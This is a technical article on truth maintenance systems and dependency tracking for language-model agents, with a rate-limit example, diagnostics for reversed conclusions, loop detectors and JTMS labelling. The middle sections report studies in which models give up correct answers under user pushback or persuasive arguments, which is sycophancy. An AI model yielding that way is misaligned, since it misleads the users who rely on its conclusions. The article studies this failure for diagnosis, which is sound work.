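# Dependency tracking for AI agents whose retrieved evidence contradicts their stored knowledge

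## Agents, stored knowledge and recorded reasons

Dependency tracking is the practice of recording the claims on which each of a program's conclusions rests, so that the program can withdraw a conclusion when one of those claims fails. Artificial intelligence researchers developed the main methods between the late 1970s and the 1990s, mostly under the name of truth maintenance. The methods have recently found a new use in agents built on large language models. Such an agent has stored knowledge from its training, looks things up while it works, and sometimes finds that the two disagree. It may then switch back and forth between the old conclusion and the new one, with no record of why it held either. *PACMI* (2026), a design for the long-term memory of agents, explicitly describes itself as a truth maintenance system whose entries are sentences in ordinary language.

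### How an agent works

A language model by itself takes in a prompt and returns text. Nothing carries over between calls except what the caller puts back into the prompt, and because the model samples its answers, the same prompt can lead to different ones. *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, locates the agent in the loop around the model. A surrounding program, the harness, selects the text that goes into the context window (the limited stretch of text the model can process at once) and lists the tools the model may call. The model proposes a step, the harness carries it out and appends the result, and the model runs again on the longer text. The survey *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) distinguishes agents from chatbots by this cycle of observing, thinking and acting.

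A tool can be anything from a calculator to a full desktop environment. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats retrieval as a somewhat separate kind of tool, one that mainly gives the model more information to reason from, whereas other tools let it change something in the world.

The claims an agent reasons from reach it by three routes: recall, saved memory and retrieved evidence. Recall is what the model can produce from training alone. Papers such as *CORAL* (2026), on recommender systems, call it parametric knowledge because it is stored in the numerical parameters adjusted during training. Recall has no record of its source. A model can produce a plausible citation for a figure it recalls, but the citation is also generated text, and the figure may not have come from the cited source. Saved memory consists of notes from earlier work. The harness can store a source,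 a date or a tool's output with each note, although many systems store only the note. Retrieved evidence comes in during the task, usually with an address and a retrieval time. This makes it easier to trace than recall, but it can still be wrong, since a web page can be years out of date.

Saved memory can also mislead an agent when the facts behind it change. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated history in which an agent verifies a software library and saves the verdict that it passed. The library passed because a model it uses passed, and that model passed because the key that signed it was valid. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions in passing that someone has revoked the key, without naming the library. Six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish the library, without mentioning the key. The agent finds the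 old verdict in memory and publishes the library without checking it again. Across such histories, an agent that stored facts separately published 62% of the objects whose failure lay further up the chain, although every saved verdict had been correct when the agent saved it.

### What counts as a belief

A belief here is a claim the agent is prepared to act on. This definition separates the claims an agent relies on from those that are merely in its context window. For example, if an agent has read that a limit is 60 but plans its next call as though the limit were 100, it believes the limit is 100, whatever it last told the user. The definition leaves open whether a language model believes things the way a person does, and the methods do not depend on the answer.

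The older literature preferred "belief" to "knowledge" as the more accurate word because, as Shapiro (1998) pointed out in *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems*, no such system can guarantee that its contents are true.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent has to send 90 requests within one minute to a web service's API (application programming interface), the set of calls through which other programs use the service. The provider sets a rate limit, a maximum number of requests per minute, and refuses any beyond it. The agent recalls a limit of 100 and concludes that it can send all 90. Before sending any, it opens the provider's documentation, which gives the limit as 60. It then searches further and finds a cached (stored) copy of a web page that gives the limit as 100.

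| Step | What the agent takes up | Requests per minute | Conclusion about the batch of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recall | 100 | Fits |
| 2 | Documentation page | 60 | Does not fit |
| 3 | Cached page | 100 | Fits |

A wrong conclusion about the limit causes problems in either direction. If the limit is 60 and the agent sends everything at once, the provider refuses 30 requests. If the limit is 100 and the agent splits the batch, it needlessly misses the one-minute deadline.

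All three figures apply to standard accounts. An enterprise account would allow 200 requests a minute, and the batch would fit no matter which of the other figures is current. The agent has not checked which kind of account it is using. It has assumed the account is standard because nothing so far has indicated otherwise, so both "fits" and "does not fit" depend on an assumption that is not in the table.

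### Contradiction and loss of support

At step 2 the agent meets a contradiction, because one kind of account cannot have a limit of 60 and a limit of 100 at the same time. If the agent had instead learned that the provider had taken down the page the recalled figure came from, it would have lost a reason to believe the limit is 100 without gaining any reason to believe it isn't.

*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) formally distinguishes withdrawing a statement from asserting its negation. If E₀ is the initial evidence and R is the part withdrawn, the reasoner has to work out its conclusions again from the remaining evidence, E₁ = E₀ \ R. Withdrawing a statement Q removes the assertion of Q and adds nothing, whereas adding "not Q" while Q is still in place produces a contradiction that someone has to resolve.

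The difference matters because a conclusion can still hold after one of its reasons is withdrawn. In the simplest task Park and colleagues set, a model has to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has priority and also scores 9, against 7 and 5 for the others, so B is still the right choice when the user withdraws the priority. Ten open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) all chose correctly at the start. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer ought to change, but only 46.7% of the time when it ought to stay the same. They tended to discard the conclusion along with the reason. Letting them write out a short line of reasoning first raised the 46.7% figure to 74.5%. The models were fairly small, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and the strongest current systems may well do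 better.

In the rate-limit case, an agent that loses its recalled figure at step 3 still has the cached page as a reason to believe the limit is 100. The page is alternative support only if it is independent of the recall. If the model learned the figure in training from an earlier copy of the same page, the agent has counted one reason twice.

Having no belief that the batch fits differs from believing that it does not fit. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) makes this distinction in a footnote, and early systems built it into their data by storing a claim and its negation as separate entries. A program could then believe one of them, neither, or, until the contradiction was detected, both. An agent should split the batch if it believes the batch does not fit, but look up the limit if it has no belief either way. Wang and colleagues apply the same principle in their memory system,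 where a verdict that has lost its support becomes "null" rather than "false", and the agent runs the check again.

### Reversal, cycling and repetition

A reversal is a change from one conclusion to its opposite, and it is not wrong in itself. The change from "fits" to "does not fit" at step 2 is justified because the provider's own documentation is new evidence that bears directly on the question.

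Step 3 is harder to judge. The cached page is new to the agent, but it may not be new evidence about today's limit. If the copy is older than the documentation page, it shows what the limit used to be. *TRACE* (2026), which deals with out-of-date memories in groups of agents, describes how a travel recommendation made before the traveller changed destination can remain historically correct but be useless for the trip now planned. If the cached copy is older, then, the agent is cycling, because it has returned to a conclusion it had already abandoned without current evidence to support it. If the copy is newer, the same move would be justified. The agent cannot tell which is true from the figures alone. It also needs the dates and its reason for giving up 100.

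Suppose the agent then opens the documentation page a second time, finds 60 again, and returns to "does not fit". This is cycling under any interpretation, even if the answer is right, because the agent had already read the page and set it aside, and the page has not changed.

An agent can repeat itself without reversing a conclusion. If it fetches the same page three times and concludes "does not fit" each time, it has wasted two calls. Some repetition is sensible, such as trying again after a network error.

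De Kleer catalogued similar kinds of waste in the search programs of the 1980s, using a toy problem with three two-way choices and some slow arithmetic. Trying every combination took 24 slow computations. The usual shortcut, which undoes the most recent choice whenever something fails, took 14, and eight of those were easy to avoid. The shortcut sometimes changed a choice that had played no part in the failure. It also retried combinations that had already failed, which most resembles cycling, and recomputed results it had discarded, which is more like repetition. De Kleer's remedy for all three was to record what each inference depended on.

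### The problem behind truth maintenance

Jon Doyle, Raymond Reiter and Johan de Kleer all worked on programs that have to draw conclusions from incomplete facts and retract some of them later. Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, asked what justifies such conclusions. People infer that a bird flies "in the absence of any information to the contrary", as Reiter put it in *On Reasoning by Default*, and drop the inference when they learn that the bird is a penguin. Classical logic does not allow this, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (Reiter, 1979) therefore proposed a logic with special rules, called defaults, for drawing such conclusions. Doyle, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked how a program could find the beliefs it has to retract. *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem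 Solving* (Doyle, 1977) proposed attaching a justification to each belief, and let a justification cite the absence of some other belief as well as the presence of one. De Kleer, at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, wanted to find faults in electronic circuits, which involves comparing several incompatible guesses about which component has failed. Doyle's design kept only one consistent set of beliefs at a time, and de Kleer built the assumption-based system so that a program could keep rival sets side by side.

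Doyle built on the work of Richard Stallman and Gerald Sussman, who in 1977 used recorded dependencies to decide which choice a program should undo. In Shapiro's example, a program has stored a hundred assertions, and the hundred-and-first reveals a contradiction. Without dependency records, the program removes the hundredth assertion and tries again, then the ninety-ninth, and so on until the contradiction disappears. With records, it can go straight to the assertions that produced the contradiction.

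A more abstract theory developed in parallel. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published postulates for rational changes of belief, now called AGM after their initials. *From Doyle to AGM*, a survey by Almeida and Casals (2026), lists the theory's three operations. Expansion adds a belief, contraction removes one, and revision adds a belief while removing whatever conflicts with it. Loss of support calls for contraction, and the clash between 60 and 100 calls for revision. Shapiro found it amazing that researchers in the two traditions hardly ever cited each other.

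### The reasoner and the truth maintenance system

In *Truth Maintenance*, McAllester (1990) judged that the lasting idea was making belief maintenance a separate module, more than any particular mechanism. One component, the reasoner (also called the "problem solver" or "inference engine"), draws conclusions about the subject. Another, the truth maintenance system (TMS), stores the reasons and works out which beliefs are currently supported. In an agent, the language model and its tools act as the reasoner, and the TMS is an ordinary program running beside them.

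The reasoner and the truth maintenance system exchange fairly little information. In the usual arrangement, which Mason (1992) describes in *A Beginner's Guide to Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems*, the reasoner sends each conclusion with its justification, in the form "q, because of p₁ and p₂" or "q, because of p₁ and the absence of r", and reports any contradiction it detects. It can query whether a claim is currently believed. It can also retrieve the reasons for a claim, and the reasons for those, until it reaches claims that depend on no others.

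The TMS does not interpret the sentences it stores. Mason stresses that it tracks derivations and does not determine whether anything is true. *Problem Solving and Truth Maintenance Systems*, a set of Temple University course notes, explains that in the simpler systems even "p" and "not p" are unrelated entries until a justification links the pair to a contradiction. The same would apply to "the limit is 60" and "the limit is 100", so the language model has to recognise that both cannot hold for a standard account and report the conflict.

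For the batch of 90, the exchange would run roughly as follows. At step 1 the model sends "the limit is 100", with recall as its source, and "the account is standard", marked as an assumption. It adds "the batch fits", justified by both. At step 2 it sends "the limit is 60", with the page's address and date, then "the batch does not fit" with its own justification, and it reports that the two limits clash. The TMS can mechanically trace the clash back to the claims behind it. Shapiro calls the choice of which claim to give up "much less clear", and at least one system of the period asked its user to choose among the candidates. Once somebody rejects the recalled limit of 100, the TMS can mark "the batch fits" as unsupported without calling the model again. When the cached page arrives at step 3, the record already contains the figure 100 and the reason for rejecting it, so the agent can check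 whether the cached page counters that reason.

Dependency tracking relies on the recorded reasons being the ones that produced the conclusion. Older reasoners applied explicit rules, so a justification recorded which rule had fired and on what inputs. The reasons a language model writes down may not be the ones that determined its answer. *PACMI* has a similar problem because its memories and evidence are both in ordinary language, and a language model has to infer how one bears on the other before the system can record anything.

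## Diagnosing why an agent reverses its conclusions

An agent that moves from "fits" to "does not fit" and back again may do so for any of five reasons. The sources may really alternate between the two conclusions. The model's answers may vary at random, or the model may adopt whatever it read last. The agent may have lost the reason for its earlier conclusion. Or the harness may have no stopping rule, so the agent keeps reconsidering a question it has already settled. All five can leave the same sequence of conclusions in a log, so to tell them apart, a developer has to look at what surrounded each reversal and then rerun part of the task with one thing changed. The diagnosis matters because a record of reasons fixes only some of these problems.

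| Cause | Sign in the log | Test that isolates it | Would a record of reasons help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sources alternate | The same call returns different results | Rerun with saved results | Partly: it keeps each result's date and origin |
| Sampling is random | The conclusion changes although nothing new came in | Rerun one step many times on identical input | A little, if the agent reuses the stored conclusion |
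| The model yields to the latest message | The conclusion matches whatever arrived last | Delete the message, or move it earlier | Partly |
| The reason was lost | The text behind the old conclusion is missing from the model's input | Put the text back | Yes, if the agent uses it |
| The loop has no stopping rule | The run continues after the evidence is complete | Replace the model with a stub that always asks to continue | No |

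Several causes can be present in one run. Checking the sources first makes sense because the log alone may explain the reversal. Random variation is the sensible next check because the tests for yielding and for lost reasons compare how often a conclusion changes with and without some piece of text.

### What to log

A developer can rerun a step only if the log contains its input. The log must include the exact text sent to the model at each call, after any summarising, along with every tool call, its arguments and its result. It must also include the model version, the sampling settings and the conclusion the agent held after each step. The conclusion is the easiest to miss because the agent may act on it without stating it.

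The harness can prompt the agent to state its conclusion in a fixed form at each step, or a program can extract it afterwards. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) extracted intermediate answers from models' written reasoning by searching for phrases such as "the answer is". They also found that remarks announcing a change of approach were more than four times as common in reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. They tested small models on competition mathematics, so a high count of such remarks in an agent's log justifies a closer look but doesn't establish an error.

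Counting reversals does not explain them either. SYCON Bench, a test of whether models hold a position over five rounds of disagreement, records when a model first abandons its position and how often it switches. As *FIGS* (2026) points out, the simulated user in that test never offers a valid reason, so every change counts as a failure. An agent's log, however, can include correct reversals. The change at step 2 of the rate-limit example was correct, but a count would score it the same as the doubtful one at step 3.

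### Repeated tool calls

Many harnesses already check for a related symptom, repeated tool calls, because a program can detect them without understanding the task. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) turns each tool name and its arguments into a fingerprint and compares it with those of the last 20 calls. If a fingerprint recurs after a warning, the harness pauses and asks the user whether to continue. Thresholds vary. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts three identical calls in a row as repetitive and reports this in 12.4% of one model's samples. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) sends a reminder after five identical calls and ends the run after eight that fail in the same way.

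The detector's inputs matter as much as its threshold. In *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, Yang, Liu and Sun (2026) ran a pilot on 30 bug-fixing tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3-Coder-Plus, and found that they could not distinguish sensible iteration from an unproductive loop using sequences of tool names alone. They also raised their threshold from two identical calls to three, partly because DeepSeek-V4-Pro had moved on unprompted after each of the three duplicates in its unassisted runs.

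*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a loop only when the agent makes the same call with the same arguments and gets the same result, so checking a status that has since changed does not count. When the harness was compressing its history, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the runs that contained a loop and 12% of those that did not. Repetition does not prove that a run will fail, however. In *Stop Going in Circles* (2026), an agent repeated steps in 44 of 134 simulated household tasks and still completed 14 of those 44.

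None of these detectors finds reversals. In the rate-limit example, the agent reverses twice without repeating a call, so none of them would trigger. A repeated call is still a useful clue, because an agent that reopens the documentation page may no longer have what it read the first time.

### Sources that alternate

Suppose the provider is lowering its limit from 100 to 60, and for an hour two of its servers return different versions of the documentation page. An agent that fetches the page three times may get 60, 100 and 60. Its conclusions then change because its evidence changes, and the log contains two different results for the same address, which explain the change. By contrast, when two sources disagree consistently, like the documentation page and the cached copy, only the order in which the agent reads them changes.

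To confirm the cause, the developer saves the search results from a single point in time and reruns the agent with them. If the reversals stop, changes in the sources caused them. If they continue, the cause is the model or the harness.

In *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave small open models documents over four turns and kept all the earlier documents in view. When misleading documents arrived on alternate turns, the models' recommendations continued to suffer after the clean evidence returned. The study also suggests that a log entry noting a conflict between sources isn't evidence that the agent has resolved it. Qwen2.5-7B acknowledged contradictions most often, in 51% of cases, and made the most dangerous recommendations, while Mistral-7B acknowledged them least often, in 12%, and was the safest. The absolute danger rates are unreliable because the automated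 judge agreed poorly with human raters and overstated the danger about threefold, but human labels did support the finding that models can notice a contradiction without resolving it.

### Random variation

Developers often try to stop a model's answers from varying by setting its temperature to zero. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, and setting it to zero reduces the variation but doesn't always remove it. *The Great Pretender* (2026) reports tests that sent each prompt ten times to two commercial models at temperature zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned identical text 98.5% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only 58.5% of the time.

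An agent can word its answer differently without changing its conclusion. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, ten times on each of 19 tasks, with simulated tools that always gave the same result for the same request. The final texts almost never matched. The agents called tools in similar sequences (0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical), but the arguments they passed to those tools were less similar (0.69). Of the runs that diverged, 60% did so within the first two steps.

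If a developer reruns the agent from the beginning, it will soon make a call that has no saved result, so it is better to start from the exact input just before the reversal and run that one step perhaps 20 times. If the model answers "fits" 11 times and "does not fit" nine times, it has no settled answer, and chance may explain the reversal.

Unanimous answers are weaker evidence of consistency than they look. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, note that 21 identical answers are compatible with a model that gives the other answer up to 13% of the time. An agent with a 13% chance of giving the minority answer, deciding afresh at each of ten steps, would give that answer at least once in about three runs out of four. Storing the conclusion helps because the agent can look it up instead of deciding again, but it doesn't make the original decision sound.

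Controlling the agent's environment removes much of the remaining variation. In *ContractBench* (2026), a set of agent tasks with a simulated clock and seeded randomness, 86.6% of model-task combinations gave the same result in all three runs. Most of the rest involved tasks that depended on timing.

### Yielding to the latest message

Researchers call it sycophancy when a model gives up an answer because a user objects. Huang and Zhang's study of sycophancy offers the best test to run on an agent's log. It covers eleven recent frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They replayed a question, the model's committed answer and one line of pushback, then replayed the same text without the pushback. The effect of the pushback is the difference between how often the model changed its answer with it and without it. Without the second replay, a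 developer would blame the user for changes the model would have made anyway.

How often a model changed its answer depended heavily on the kind of pushback. On 240 moral questions, a user who stated the opposite opinion with fair confidence raised GPT-5 mini's rate of change by 38.1 percentage points, while a mild challenge that proposed no other answer raised it by 4.7. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, with a rise of 13.1 points under the stated opinion and 21.7 under the mild challenge. Across the models, sensitivity to one kind of pushback was almost unrelated to sensitivity to the other. Neither kind moved Opus 5 when it answered in its own words. A developer who tests an agent with "are you sure?" therefore learns little about how it handles a flat contradiction.

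Averages also hide the cases most likely to cause cycling, which are questions where the model's own answers were already divided. The stated opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on these questions than on ones the model always answered the same way. For Sonnet 5, the effect was 91.7 points on its ten most evenly divided questions and 25.5 points overall. So a step that splits 11 to 9 when replayed is also one where the next message is likely to decide the outcome.

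An agent that changes its answer after pushback may be correcting an error. On arithmetic problems with known answers, Sonnet 4.6 usually responded to pressure by working the problem again, and most of those replies reached the correct answer. Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work, and when given an opinion, it abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones. Keeping the model's replies in the log lets a reader see whether it reworked the problem or only changed its answer.

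In an agent, the latest message is more often a tool result than a complaint. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, come closer to this by removing the social pressure. They instructed a model to write an argument for a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. In a fresh session the model answered the question, and if it was right, it then saw the argument and answered again. The questions covered 57 subjects, and all the models ran at temperature zero with extended reasoning switched off. They gave up correct answers at very different rates:

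| Model | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 64.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17.5% |

The length of the argument made little difference on average. Telling the models that they had written the argument in an earlier session raised the rate for every model, by 7.1 points on average and by 18.7 for Qwen3.5 4B. This is a concern for anyone who gives an agent its own saved notes, because the agent may give a wrong note extra weight simply because it wrote it.

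Newer models are better at resisting pressure to change their conclusions, but they can still give way when it is sustained. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) put models through 20 turns of emotional appeals and sceptical arguments against claims such as 2 + 2 = 4. Models available in February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted approaches that had worked on models from October 2025. Every model still gave way at some point, though the study counted suspending judgment as giving way and required only one lapse in five runs.

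Deleting the latest message is a clean test when the message contains no evidence. The cached page at step 3 contains some, so deleting it would change a sensible agent's conclusion too. The developer should therefore also swap the order, presenting the cached page before the documentation page. If the agent says "fits" when the cached page comes last and "does not fit" when the documentation comes last, with the dates visible both times, then the order is determining its answer. This test does not show which source the agent should trust.

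Recording the reasons for a conclusion gives an agent some protection against abandoning it under pressure, even when the conclusion is wrong. Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet 4.6's arithmetic answers with prepared texts. Pressure raised the rate at which the model abandoned its answer by 4 to 6 points when the text contained the full correct derivation, compared with 17 to 32 points when it contained just the computed value and the verdict. A derivation with a planted error also made the model less likely to abandon the wrong answer under some kinds of pushback. The benefit of the correct derivation was unclear on a fresh set of problems, so these results are suggestive at best.

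### Lost reasons

Agents lose the reasons for their conclusions most obviously when the context window fills up. The harness replaces older material with a summary, which may keep "the limit is 60" but drop the source, or drop both. If this caused a reversal, the model's input at that moment no longer contains the reason for the old conclusion.

Restoring a missing record tests whether its absence caused the reversal. Chen and colleagues did this for tool calls, using Qwen3-8B on tasks that require many steps. They took 300 compressed histories, each ending just before the model's next action, and made two versions of each, one with the most recent call and its result and one without. They then sampled the next action eight times from each version. The model immediately repeated the call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% without it. Compression also raised the share of whole runs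 containing a loop from 29.0% to 57.3%. Of the three Gemini models they ran with and without compression, Gemini 3.1 Pro looped least, but its rate rose the most under compression, by a factor of 2.9.

For the rate-limit agent, the developer would restore one line to the input at step 3: "rejected 100 because the provider's documentation gives 60". If the agent answered "fits" in 18 of 20 runs before the change and in only three afterward, the missing reason was probably the cause. The developer should also rerun the step with a line of similar length that gives no reason. Huang and Zhang found that padding that only claimed careful deliberation gave much of the same protection as a real rationale, so added text can steady an answer even when it gives no reason.

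Keeping the record does not guarantee that the model will use it. In a quarter of the compressed runs, Qwen3-8B repeated a call that its context still contained word for word. When summaries listed every action already tried, the loop rate was between 52.0% and 62.7%, about the same as with ordinary summaries. These experiments concern repeated calls, and the results might differ for reversed conclusions. But they suggest that pasting a list of reasons into the prompt is a weaker form of dependency tracking than having a program check the record.

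Park and colleagues studied a less obvious kind of loss, in which the model loses one reason while another remains in its context. They asked each question before and after withdrawing one item of evidence, and kept the whole exchange, including the model's first answer, in context the second time. Each case has one version where the right answer stays the same after the withdrawal and one where it changes.

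The ten models were three sizes each of Qwen3 and Gemma 3, plus Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B. Besides the task of choosing a candidate by priority or score, Park and colleagues used bAbI, a set of short stories whose facts change over time, and two sets of logic problems, FOLIO and ProofWriter. The figures below are average accuracy in percent, for direct answers and for answers with a short written chain of thought.

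| Task | Before withdrawal | Answer should stay: direct | Answer should stay: with reasoning | Answer should change: direct | Answer should change: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

On three of the four tasks, the models were worse at keeping an answer than at changing it. bAbI was the exception when the models answered directly. The logic problems are harder to interpret because the models often had the wrong answer before any information was withdrawn. Writing out some reasoning helped on every task when the answer should have stayed the same. The reasoning also revealed a common mistake, in which some models dropped a candidate from the comparison after it lost its priority and chose the better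 of the other two.

Prompting the models to be more careful helped little. Across five models, an instruction to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 points on cases where the conclusion should stay the same, compared with 1.4 points for a general request to be accurate. On FOLIO, the review instruction slightly lowered accuracy. Fine-tuning on examples of the task raised accuracy on the same cases far more, by 31.5 to 53.2 points depending on the task, and took Qwen3-14B from 17.1% to 99.8% on the priority task. Training on the priority task alone raised accuracy on the other tasks by only 2.0 to 6.0 points on average, and Llama 3.1 8B got 10.8 points worse on FOLIO. The tuned models may have learned how these particular puzzles work without learning to reassess evidence in general.

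A truth maintenance system would avoid the error by checking for another justification, as long as someone had recorded the candidate's score as one. A developer can easily reuse the test design with a frontier model by giving an agent two independent reasons for a conclusion, withdrawing one, and checking whether the agent still holds the conclusion.

### Loops without a stopping rule

Sometimes the harness is entirely at fault. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an infinite agentic loop as a path through the program that can keep triggering model calls, tool calls or handovers between agents without an effective limit. The researchers scanned the source code of 6,549 open-source agent projects without running any agents. After GPT-5.5 had filtered out weak candidates, their scanner reported 74 problems, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects.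 The most common patterns were retries without a limit (17 cases), unlimited rounds of tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no maximum number of turns (14).

A loop that has an exit condition may still never end. In one project, the loop ends when the model stops requesting web searches, so whether the program halts depends on the model's output. A virtual assistant from NVIDIA had a similar flaw. Whenever the model returned an empty reply, the code added the message "Respond with a real output" and tried again, with no limit on the number of attempts. Fewer than 1% of the projects had a confirmed problem, but the scanner checks only for loops that are visible in the code. It would not report an agent that keeps reversing its conclusions inside a properly capped loop.

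A developer can test for a missing step limit by replacing the model with a stub that always asks for another tool call. If the program never halts, it has no effective limit. Adding one saves money but does not settle the question the agent was working on. If the rate-limit agent starts with "fits" at step 1 and reverses its answer at every step, a limit of three steps ends the run on "fits" and a limit of four ends it on "does not fit".

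The same problem can arise within a single model call, when the model reaches a correct answer but changes it as it keeps reasoning. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) made two open models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, reason for set lengths between 500 and 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words) by adding the word "Wait" whenever a model tried to finish early. They ran the models at temperature zero and divided the number of answers that changed from right to wrong by the number that changed from wrong to right. For DeepSeek-R1-32B on competition mathematics, the cumulative ratio was 0.22 at 1,000 tokens, 1.09 at 7,000 and 7.55 at 16,000. The ratio also rose in long reasoning that was not forced, so the added "Wait" does not explain the whole increase.

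The size of the effect is doubtful because the counts do not fit the paper's accuracy figures. Zhou and colleagues list 61 changes from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right after 8,000 tokens, which should lower accuracy, but accuracy rose from 53.8% at 8,000 tokens to 54.9% at 16,000. It peaked between those points at 55.8%, so the safer reading is that very long reasoning stopped helping and may have done slight harm.

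The individual cases are more convincing. Zhou and colleagues read 80 of the changes from right to wrong and judged that in 54 the model had explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it. In one, the model correctly counted 220 arrangements, then double-checked and changed its answer to 198. The evidence had not changed between the two answers, so a truth maintenance system would have had nothing to withdraw unless the model reported its reconsideration as a reason.

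## Recording a reason for each belief

A truth maintenance system can withdraw a conclusion only if the reasoner has reported what the conclusion depends on. *Forward Reasoning and Dependency-Directed Backtracking in a System for Computer-Aided Circuit Analysis* (Stallman and Sussman, 1976) describes a program that recorded these dependencies automatically. Whenever the program deduced a fact about a circuit, it stored the rule and the earlier facts it had used. Users could read these records as explanations, and the program used them to narrow its search after a wrong guess.

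In that program, adding a fact never removed another fact's support unless the two led to a contradiction. Doyle (1976), in *The Use of Dependency Relationships in the Control of Reasoning*, proposed a more general system in which a new fact could remove support without a contradiction, because a reason might depend on the absence of some belief. The system therefore had to recheck old beliefs whenever it gained a new one. Doyle summarised the finished design in 1977 and published it in full in 1979. Researchers now call it a justification-based truth maintenance system, or JTMS.

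### Nodes and support lists

A JTMS keeps one node for each claim the reasoner reports. The node holds the claim, any reasons for it, and a label, which is IN if at least one reason currently holds and OUT if none does. OUT means only that the claim lacks support, so "the batch fits" and "the batch does not fit" can both be OUT.

The usual kind of reason is a support-list justification, which consists of two lists of nodes, an in-list and an out-list. It is valid when every node on the in-list is IN and every node on the out-list is OUT. Either list can be empty.

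If both lists are empty, the justification is always valid and the node is a premise. "The model recalled a limit of 100" makes a good premise because it reports an event that happened whether or not the figure is right. A node with a non-empty out-list is an assumption. "The account is standard" has an empty in-list and "the account is enterprise" on its out-list, so the agent believes it until it gets a reason to believe the account is enterprise. "The batch fits" has entries only on its in-list, so it is an ordinary derived conclusion.

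Developers should use premises sparingly, because a JTMS never gives one up to resolve a contradiction. If the agent entered "the standard limit is 100" as a premise, it would keep that belief even if a documentation page contradicted it. It's safer for the agent to enter the fact that it recalled the figure as a premise and the figure itself as an assumption, with "the recalled figure is wrong" on the assumption's out-list, so that it can give the figure up.

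A node can have several justifications and is IN if at least one of them is valid. The system picks a valid justification as the node's current support and keeps the rest in reserve.

### Well-founded support

Checking each justification separately can leave an agent with beliefs that support only each other. Suppose the agent recalls a limit of 100 requests a minute and calculates that this is 6,000 an hour. Later it needs the per-minute figure again and calculates it from the hourly one. Both calculations are correct, and "100 a minute" now has two justifications, the recall and the hourly figure. If the agent then rejects the recall, each figure still has a valid justification in the other, so the agent would go on believing both even though nothing else supports them.

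A JTMS therefore requires support to be well founded. One must be able to trace a node's reasons, and the reasons for those, down to nodes with empty in-lists without meeting the starting node again. McAllester sets the same condition for truth maintenance systems generally: if Q is among the reasons for P, then P must not be among the reasons for Q.

Loops like this are common. Doyle noted that they arise naturally wherever two facts are equivalent, as the two rates are here. Stallman and Sussman found that backtracking could leave facts supporting each other in a circle if the program stored only one derivation for each fact. They had the program store every derivation so that it could look for one that was not circular.

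An agent with saved memory can reason in a circle across sessions. For example, it might conclude that a limit is 100, save a note saying so, and a week later read the note as evidence that the limit is 100. The system can detect the circle only if the harness recorded which conclusion the note came from.

### Relabelling

When a new justification arrives, the system first checks whether it makes any difference. If the node is already IN, or if the justification is not valid, the system stores the justification and stops. Otherwise it relabels, in roughly these steps:

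1. It collects the node, every node whose label depends on it, every node that depends on those, and so on. The dependence can run through either list.
2. It clears the labels of all the nodes it has collected, so that for the moment they are neither IN nor OUT.
3. It looks for cleared nodes that it can settle using only labels already in place. A node becomes IN if one of its justifications is valid and OUT if all of them have failed. Each new label may settle further nodes, so the system repeats this until nothing changes.
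4. Any nodes still without a label depend on each other in a loop. If the loop runs only through in-lists, the system marks them all OUT.
5. It checks whether any node that stands for a contradiction has become IN, and it tells the reasoner which beliefs have changed.

Clearing the labels at step 2 prevents circular support. When the agent rejects the recalled figure, the system clears "100 a minute" and "6,000 an hour" together. Neither can become IN before the other does, so both reach step 4 without a label and go OUT. If the system kept the old labels while it checked, it would find a valid justification for each.

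In Step 1, an IN node depends only on the justification that the system chose as its support, so the system doesn't need to recheck the node when a reserve justification fails. An OUT node depends on all its justifications, since any of them might become valid. This limits rechecking to the nodes that a change could affect. Stallman and Sussman's program re-examined every fact whenever any fact went OUT, and Doyle pointed out that most of this effort was unnecessary.

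Loops that run through out-lists are harder to deal with. Some have no stable labelling, and the procedure Mason describes never finishes on them.

### Dependency-directed backtracking

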